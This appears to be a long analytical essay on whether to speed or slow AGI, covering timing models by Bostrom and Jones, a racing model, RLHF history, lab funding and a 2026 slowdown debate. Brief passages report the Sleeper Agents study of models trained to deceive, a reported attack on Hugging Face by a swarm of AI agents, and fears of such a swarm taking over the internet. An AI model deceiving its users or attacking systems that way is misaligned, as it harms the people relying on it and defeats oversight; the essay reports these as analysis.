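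Ord concludes that faster progress could be good or bad overall, and that we know too little about how humanity will end to say which. Economists might answer that losses in the distant future count for less. The forum post *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies?* quotes Ord's reply that progress would then amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today." He prefers to speed up some kinds of progress relative to others. By that reasoning, bringing AGI forward on its own is worse than bringing everything forward, because the danger arrives sooner but the research that might control it does not.

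### The same sum for people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026). That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If AGI ended all death as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would deprive 0.75 percent of people of their entire future, and extinction would deprive everyone of theirs. If only people alive today count, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by about 7 percentage points, seven million times as much as in the longtermist calculation.

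The two results differ so much because they weigh deaths during the wait differently. To a longtermist, each death is a real loss but hardly changes the total, because the long future still goes ahead with other people in it. If only present people count, nobody born later can make up for someone who dies too soon. Each year of waiting removes 0.75 percent of the people who could benefit, so the calculation works as if the whole future lasted about 130 years.

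The figure of 0.75 is also close to the highest defensible one, since it assumes that everyone would immediately get a perfect cure for everything. Amodei guesses that about half of the health benefits of AI would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. If AGI prevented only half of all deaths, the break-even point would fall by half. It would fall further if the cures added 20 years to a person's life instead of ending death, because the average person would lose about 40 years to extinction.

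### Bostrom's case for moving sooner

Bostrom's 2026 paper studies this second calculation at length. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. Many critics of AI instead compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If AGI succeeds, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, for as long as they live. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose that the choice is between launching AGI now, with a probability x that it kills everyone, and never launching it. Launching raises life expectancy if:

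(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

With a gain of only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 percent.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also works out how long it would be best to wait. He assumes that safety research reduces the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year. These are some of his results, by the risk at the start:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
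|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delaying AGI is pointless if the risk barely falls in the meantime, and a short delay is enough if the risk falls very fast. The best delay is longest when the risk is high and falls slowly.

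Some of these waits end while the danger is still large, even though they sound cautious. By Bostrom's formula, people should launch once another year of research would lower the risk by less than about 2.5 percentage points times the chance that the launch succeeds. In the 10 percent row, that happens when AGI still has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. The threshold is then 2.5 × 0.81, or about 2 points, and another year of research would lower the risk by slightly less.

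The formula also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. That is more than three times the share of people who die each year, because most people alive today are young enough to have a low risk of death for decades. If we use 0.75 percent instead, the risk at launch in the 10 percent row falls from 19 percent to 6 percent, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50 percent grows from about 9 years to about 20. The right answer is probably somewhere in between, because people grow older while they wait. Bostrom's conclusion that AGI is worth a considerable risk still holds with the lower rate, but his short waits depend heavily on the higher one.

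In Bostrom's model, if people discount future years by 3 percent annually, a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year justifies waiting 29 years, compared with no wait in the table. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once, and when Bostrom allows for a mild form of this caution, most waits become a little longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off usually shortens the wait, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

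Bostrom then distinguishes the years before AGI exists from a pause after somebody has built it but not yet released it widely. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards, they can test AGI itself and use it to help with their work. He assumes that safety research would then progress very fast for weeks or months and fast for about another year, after which the easier problems would run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

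This advice depends on safety research speeding up so much at the end. It also requires somebody to hold back a finished and extremely valuable product. Bostrom thinks a company with a lead over its rivals could use some of that lead to pause, although current leads last only a few months. He sees more dangers in a government ban, which could move the work to the military or to less careful countries, or could become permanent. A pause that comes too early might also make people less willing to accept a later one that would do more good.

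*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* angered some people who share Bostrom's worries about AI. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who is 58, writes that the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would repeat the surgery comparison and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom had left himself open to this, but he had also stated the limits of his analysis in a preface to the forum version. He wrote that he had planned to cover future generations too, but left them out because the paper was already so long, and that nobody could decide on the best date without considering them.

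### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The benefit of AGI considered so far has been longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept to become richer. He imagines a society that can run an AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figure, and he chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

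The society should keep running the AI as long as:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

For the United States, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10 ÷ 1 = 10. Because the left side is smaller, the society should start running the AI. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises. When it reaches 10, the society should switch the AI off.

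How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma):

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, however rich they already are. A 55-fold rise is then worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, and even infinite wealth would make people only somewhat better off than Americans are today. Economists commonly use values in this range, so the answer depends on a seemingly technical choice, and just as much on the risk. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the right side of the inequality falls to 5, and the society should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three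 values is correct.

Jones finds an important exception when AI also helps people live longer. Extinction would take away years of life, and longer lives add more of them. Extra years also do not lose their value as quickly as extra money does, so large risks can be acceptable even to someone who cares a great deal about the future. The case for taking a large risk is much stronger on both Jones's model and Bostrom's if AGI greatly extends human life, but a doubled lifespan is among the most speculative of Amodei's predictions.

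Jones counts future generations and can still accept a one-in-three chance that they never exist, because the society in his model cannot pause AI and resume later. If it switches the AI off, consumption stays at the same level for ever, so the growth is worth as much to later generations as to people alive now. The size of the future population therefore appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If the society could stop, make the AI safer and start again, it would lose only a few years of growth, and Bostrom's 2003 argument would apply. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for growth without AI and for safety research during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

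### The accelerationist argument

Accelerationists think that AI should advance as fast as possible because delay means that more people die and welfare is lower. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder.

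Effective altruists can't easily dismiss the accelerationist argument, because it resembles Singer's argument about the drowning child. If letting someone die is as bad as Singer thinks, then a person who delays a cure bears serious responsibility for the deaths that result. The argument also doesn't depend on believing in trillions of future people. Someone who distrusts all claims about the next million years can still conclude that the 62 million people who die each year should come first.

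But anyone who counts those deaths as a reason not to delay also has to count the deaths that haste could cause. If a year's delay cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, it would in expectation save about 80 million people who are alive today. That is more than the 62 million who would die during that year, even if AGI could have saved all of them. If the delay cut the risk by only half a percentage point, it would save about 40 million, and Andreessen would be right by this measure. The argument for speed therefore depends not only on AGI's benefits but also on the danger being very small or on waiting doing little to reduce it.

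There is a reasonable case against pausing early. If researchers can learn how to control AGI only by working on systems close to it, they will learn little from an early pause. Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later rests on this idea. His advice supports Andreessen only until AGI exists, because Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful then.

Another reply is that the best date differs from person to person, and an average over everyone alive hides these differences. A gamble that makes sense for a woman of 85 may be a bad one for her grandson, who can expect to live another 70 years without AGI and could wait for a safer version. She may also prefer to wait for his sake. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and notes that people may care about future generations too.

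Slowing AGI would also not necessarily slow medicine. AlphaFold is not a general intelligence, and a government could restrict the largest general models while funding more specialised tools. How much this would achieve is uncertain, since Amodei expects most of the gains to come from systems that do everything a biologist does. But any success would reduce what people lose by waiting for AGI. Bostrom calculates that if people learned that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they would lose less from a 50-year wait than they now would from a ten-year wait.

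## Why did people who feared AGI decide to build it?

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

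A person can accept the whole longtermist case for waiting and still reason as Altman did, because one company's waiting doesn't delay AGI if the others carry on. In that case, founding another company changes only who builds AGI, how carefully, and how soon. This reasoning was familiar to effective altruists, who already judged careers and donations by their counterfactual impact.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei recalls that he once doubted whether to work in AI at all. Some people compared building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He decided that the odds depend on its builders' choices, and that a careful company could make the total risk lower than it would be without that company.

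### What the argument needs

Suppose a careful new company has a probability q of becoming the leader, and that its leadership would lower the risk of disaster by g percentage points. Its arrival also adds competition, which raises the risk by a points whoever wins. Founding the company makes the world safer only if:

q × g > a

If q is 30 percent and g is 10 points, the left side is 3 points. If the extra competition adds 4 points of risk, the world would be safer without the company, even if it were the most careful one in the field. The argument's three premises are claims about these numbers, which nobody has measured.

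The first premise is that AGI is coming anyway. If so, starting another lab does little harm, provided that rivals would build AGI at about the same time without it. A lab that brings AGI forward from 2040 to 2035 takes away five years of safety research, even if somebody would have built AGI eventually. The premise also becomes more accurate as people act on it. Anthropic followed OpenAI, Musk started xAI in 2023, and each new company gave the next founders more evidence that nobody was going to stop.

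The second premise is that safety research needs the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of Anthropic, told Vox in 2023 that experiments on frontier models were the main bottleneck. His colleague Evan Hubinger was then planning to train a version of Claude to deceive its users, to test whether standard safety training would remove the deception. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published results from this line of work as *Sleeper Agents*. The training often failed, and the deceptive behaviour persisted most in the largest models. This is good evidence for Kaplan's view, since the training would have looked more effective if they had studied only small models.

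But the premise supports access to frontier models more directly than it supports owning them, since outsiders can run such experiments if a company gives them access. Kaplan's side can answer that a company may refuse or withdraw access, so somebody careful has to own a model to be sure of having it. The frontier keeps moving, though, so a company that needs the most capable models for its safety research also has a reason to build the next one, and the premise doesn't specify when it should stop.

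The third premise is that a leading company can influence its rivals and governments. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top." When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field.

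Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objects to this trade in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's race for influence is also a race to superintelligence, and that it draws other companies into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also points to Amodei's remark that the strategy works to some extent from second place. If so, a safety-minded company has less need to lead than its founders supposed.

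### The race to the precipice

Two years before OpenAI was founded, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Bostrom's institute, presented a mathematical model of the danger of a race to build the first powerful AI. In the model, n teams compete. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

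A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra chance of causing a disaster itself, which is ε times its 1/n chance of winning. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

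se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

In the model, teams take full precautions if μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is at least the number of teams (n) multiplied by the enmity between them (e). Below that threshold, adding teams or increasing enmity makes everyone less safe. Raising μ makes everyone safer, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

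Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when it is weak, because caution would leave it almost no chance. When every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins, but its safety depends on its lead. If the runner-up is close behind, the leader has to cut corners to stay in front. For μ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
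|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

There are exceptions. If μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

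In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. The labs now compare their models on the same public benchmarks, and even freely downloadable models trail the best private ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI figures in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This puts the labs much closer to the last column of the table, with narrow leads.

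The model weakens the case for founding a third lab. With full knowledge and maximum enmity, a third team adds about 11 points of risk. If it had a one-in-three chance of leading, it would have to lower the risk by about 34 points when it led to offset that increase.

Founders can fairly reply that the model leaves out their main reason for entering, which is that they would be more careful than their rivals. All its teams have the same enmity and follow the same rule, so none is more careful by temperament. But adding a careful team helps less than one might hope. If one team always takes full precautions and its only rival takes none, the careful team wins only if its capability is more than one point higher, which happens one time in eight when μ = 2. To win more often, it has to be much more capable or give up some of its caution.

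Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share discoveries and build trust. OpenAI's later promise to assist a rival that came close to building AGI follows the same logic. Their model assumes that the first AI determines the outcome. If several labs have powerful systems for years, a careful lab could still influence the outcome without finishing first.

### Human feedback as a test case

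Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest example of safety research that also helped the labs' products. Paul Christiano, Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The alignment problem they were trying to solve was that people often know what they want from a system but cannot write it down as a formula. A backflip, for example, is hard to specify, but anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons.

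For a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same question. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model.

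In 2022 OpenAI applied this to GPT-3, which had been trained to continue text and often failed to follow users' instructions. The company's testers preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, and Google and others hurried to release rivals.

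Critics in the rationalist community charged that alignment researchers had helped start the race they feared. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had contributed a good deal to ChatGPT's success, and that this success had brought enormous investment into the field. Paul Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the work had probably sped up AI somewhat but had done more good than harm. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF before long for commercial reasons. He also thought researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study how it fails and try more difficult ones. And if the labs had left their models awkward to use, he argued, people would have underestimated them for longer and had a worse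 shock later.

Christiano is probably right that somebody else would have developed RLHF, because its commercial value was so large. But this also limits the credit that safety researchers can claim. If companies would soon have developed it anyway, the world would soon have had most of its safety benefits too. The researchers' contribution would then be having RLHF a year or two early, which includes both the extra safety research and the extra investment. These two effects are hard to separate with confidence, since ChatGPT also depended on a stronger base model, a simple interface and free access.

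In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic says that it had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders rushed out ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Holding Claude back did not prevent the race, which fits the first premise. But Anthropic had added to the pressure on OpenAI without releasing anything, and that pressure is the harm *a* in the calculation above.

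### Should altruists take the jobs?

Thousands of people faced a smaller version of the founders' choice when they considered working for a lab. 80,000 Hours had long listed openings at OpenAI and DeepMind on its job board and encouraged some readers to apply, but it became more guarded as worry about the race grew. In 2022 it published anonymous answers from people in the field, who disagreed widely about whether someone worried about AI should ever take a job that makes models more capable. In its 2023 guide, it said that a job at a leading lab could be among the best options for some people but could also do harm, and it advised readers to judge each role separately and be wary of work that mainly advances capabilities.

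In July 2024, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI, Raymond Arnold of LessWrong asked 80,000 Hours to remove the company from its job board. 80,000 Hours declined and kept listing OpenAI jobs that it considered safety or security roles. In 2025 it announced that it would focus mainly on helping AGI go well, so its advice on working at AI labs now matters more than when AI was one of several causes.

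People usually defend taking a capabilities job by arguing that if one applicant declines, the company will hire the next best, so the applicant adds little to the race and may learn useful skills or speak up at important moments. The argument works only if the two candidates would behave differently in some important way. An engineer who writes the same code her replacement would have written has little effect. She does good if she objects to a reckless launch when her replacement would have kept quiet, but only if somebody listens.

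Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that she found it odd that people who expected AI to kill everyone had given so little thought to delaying it. Many had dismissed delay as hopeless, but Grace pointed out that people have held back from other technologies with obvious value, including human cloning, geoengineering and the genetic engineering experiments that biologists suspended in the 1970s. She also denied that AI is necessarily an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, a country is better off with the weapon than without it. But if AGI is likely to kill its makers too, even a selfish competitor has reason to stop once it understands the danger.

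Her examples are somewhat easier cases than AGI. Nobody stood to earn a trillion dollars from human cloning, and AI labs see commercial gains long before any catastrophe. But the examples do refute the claim that nobody can ever slow a technology down, which the strongest form of the first premise depends on.

Campaigners for a pause object to safety-minded people working at AI labs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and PauseAI began organising protests later that year. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has argued that safety-minded employees give the labs talent and a good reputation, and make the public believe that responsible people are in control. Salaries, shares and friendships also make it harder for these employees to conclude that their employer should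 stop. These critics say that if the same people left and campaigned for a binding pause, AGI might no longer be inevitable. Defenders of lab jobs doubt that a few hundred more protesters would change American policy, let alone Chinese policy, and worry that the labs would replace those who left with people who care less about safety.

### A resignation and a change of pace

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic making models more capable through his work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek site that relayed his Wall Street Journal interview. He found its efforts sincere but came to think that no company could build AGI responsibly without government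 action or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon directly attacked the argument from counterfactual impact in a series of posts on X. They reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed them in translation. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company, one that would require extraordinary confidence that no better path existed. He thought there was a better path, since agreements between American labs had become more feasible after warnings such as that summer's attack on the company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He added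 that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on capability improvements.

Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that Coxon was right about the danger. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes his personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. This admission is more damaging than the estimate, because Anthropic had spent five years building frontier models partly to learn how to make them safe. Hubinger could still say that nobody else has a plan either, and that this is a reason to keep looking.

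Days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
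2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would have had only weak models to study, which he compares to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. The timing is awkward for Amodei, because the labs now have to arrange a slowdown when the commercial stakes are far higher than in 2023.

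The essay also weakens the first premise. If a few companies can agree to slow down, the speed of AI was partly their choice. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators as well, which is some evidence for the Race to the Top. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the call but expected companies to hold back releases while continuing research. Governments were less willing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins," while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper had some grounds for this, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. In the race model's terms, he was asking for cooperation while enmity stayed high.

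Anthropic had to explain its position to investors that autumn, when it filed to sell shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It adds that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors without similar constraints. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will accept the other limits on pace only if the whole industry does.

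That fits the argument Anthropic's founders started from, since a careful company that slows down alone may lose its place to a careless one. It also means the company's restraint depends on its rivals and on governments. According to Mowshowitz, the filing describes using AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic will lose to its competitors if it fails at this. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following his proposals voluntarily, but he still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable.

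## What did the movement contribute to founding and funding the labs?

DeepMind is more than a year older than the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the movement its name. People who say that the movement created the AI labs are therefore often talking about an older and smaller circle of people who read Yudkowsky and Bostrom or went to the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that Yudkowsky's institute started in 2006. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, treats Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the field's prominent researchers in the 2000s.

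The two groups soon overlapped. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, was an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute and spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. The older circle could offer a lab ideas and a few rich friends at a time when almost nobody took AGI seriously. Effective altruism became a large source of money and recruits only later.

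### DeepMind and the Singularity crowd

In 2009 Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, gave a talk predicting that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 and might be impossible to control. The historian Sebastian Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that the talk led to the founding of DeepMind (*Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*). Legg had read Yudkowsky's arguments and commented on LessWrong for months.

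Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman then needed money for a goal that most investors thought absurd. In 2010 Hassabis went to a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, had spent a year preparing and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), becoming DeepMind's first major investor.

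Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, also came to DeepMind through Yudkowsky. He found one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 and spent most of a year reading the rest. They met in 2009 and talked for four hours, and Tallinn then gave the institute $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000 and Thiel's foundation had given $1.6 million, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* Tallinn joined DeepMind's board, but he missed its first funding round and ended up with only about 1 percent of the company.

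Two of Yudkowsky's donors helped pay for an attempt to build the AGI he feared. But Yudkowsky was not the reason Hassabis wanted to build it. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd." Hassabis got an introduction, some early money and a few people who took him seriously from that crowd.

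DeepMind soon ran short of money. Thiel stopped investing in late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and, surprisingly for that date, too mainstream. Google bought it in January 2014 for $650 million. Facebook had offered the founders more but would not accept their conditions on safety oversight and military use.

### Musk, Bostrom and the founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk began to worry about AI when he met Hassabis around 2012. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars partly to escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis answered that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk had not thought of this and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later gave him a fuller account of the danger, and in August 2014 he recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than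 nuclear weapons.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, held a private conference in Puerto Rico. It brought together people building AI, including Hassabis and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, and people who feared it, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk, as the podcast episode *The Scouts* recounts. Thousands of people then signed an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million.

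Sam Altman was reading the same authors. In his blog posts on machine intelligence that winter, he praised Bostrom's book and thanked several people for commenting on drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. So effective altruists and their friends were part of Altman's conversations about AI months before he founded a lab. In 2023 Altman said that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI (The Spectator, *The end is nigh*). Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI was a disaster, did not welcome the credit.

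Musk had other reasons too. He had tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2014, and Fortune reports that Google's purchase scared him into starting a rival. At his birthday party in July 2015, he argued about AI with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, who called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. He then attended the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, and Hassabis later felt that Musk had used what he heard there against him. A few weeks after the party, Musk had the dinner with Altman and several researchers that led to OpenAI. He then helped recruit Sutskever from Google, which further damaged his friendship with Page, according to Fortune (2023).

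It is hard to say how much of this was fear of extinction and how much was rivalry. The two probably reinforced each other, since Musk's dislike of Google would have mattered less to him if he had thought AGI harmless or impossible.

### The $30 million grant

OpenAI's founders and backers announced $1 billion in pledges in December 2015. Open Philanthropy was not among them. It began funding OpenAI in 2017, when it recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

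Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from how OpenAI used the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than any group that studied risks without building the most advanced systems.

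In the same year Open Philanthropy gave Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, $3.75 million over three years. It had made a smaller grant in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. The movement's largest funder therefore gave eight times as much to a company building AGI as to the organisation that had first warned of the dangers.

The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy wrote on the same page that it had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the two best candidates for a partnership "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors," but did not say which advisers it meant. Even if it meant other people, a reader could reasonably wonder how independent the advice was. According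 to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy removed most such disclosures from its website that August to protect people's privacy, but kept a few that mattered to the case for a grant.

Critics immediately questioned the price. In the discussion under his post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) considered the suggestion that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and could find nobody else able to absorb it. He answered that this would contradict Open Philanthropy's own statement that the purpose was the partnership. If that was the purpose, Open Philanthropy had paid $30 million for influence over a non-profit whose leaders it described as already sharing its values.

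The money may also have mattered more than its donors intended. OpenAI later said the non-profit had received about $130 million in donations, far below the $1 billion pledged, which would make the grant nearly a quarter of the total. Musk left in February 2018, and OpenAI suddenly needed new financing. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and after that the grant's $10 million a year made little difference.

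Supporters of the grant think a seat on OpenAI's board was well worth the money and helped keep alignment on the agenda. Some effective altruists think the grant's larger effect, for better or worse, was to make OpenAI look like a good place for their friends to work. Karnofsky said in a 2023 interview that it was neither one of Open Philanthropy's better grants nor one of its worse ones. He had left the board in 2021, when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was starting a competitor. Other directors with ties to the movement later took part in Altman's brief removal.

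### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. By the end of that year he was leaving, along with his sister and several colleagues. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) put the group at eleven people, while Metz and colleagues put it at about 15.

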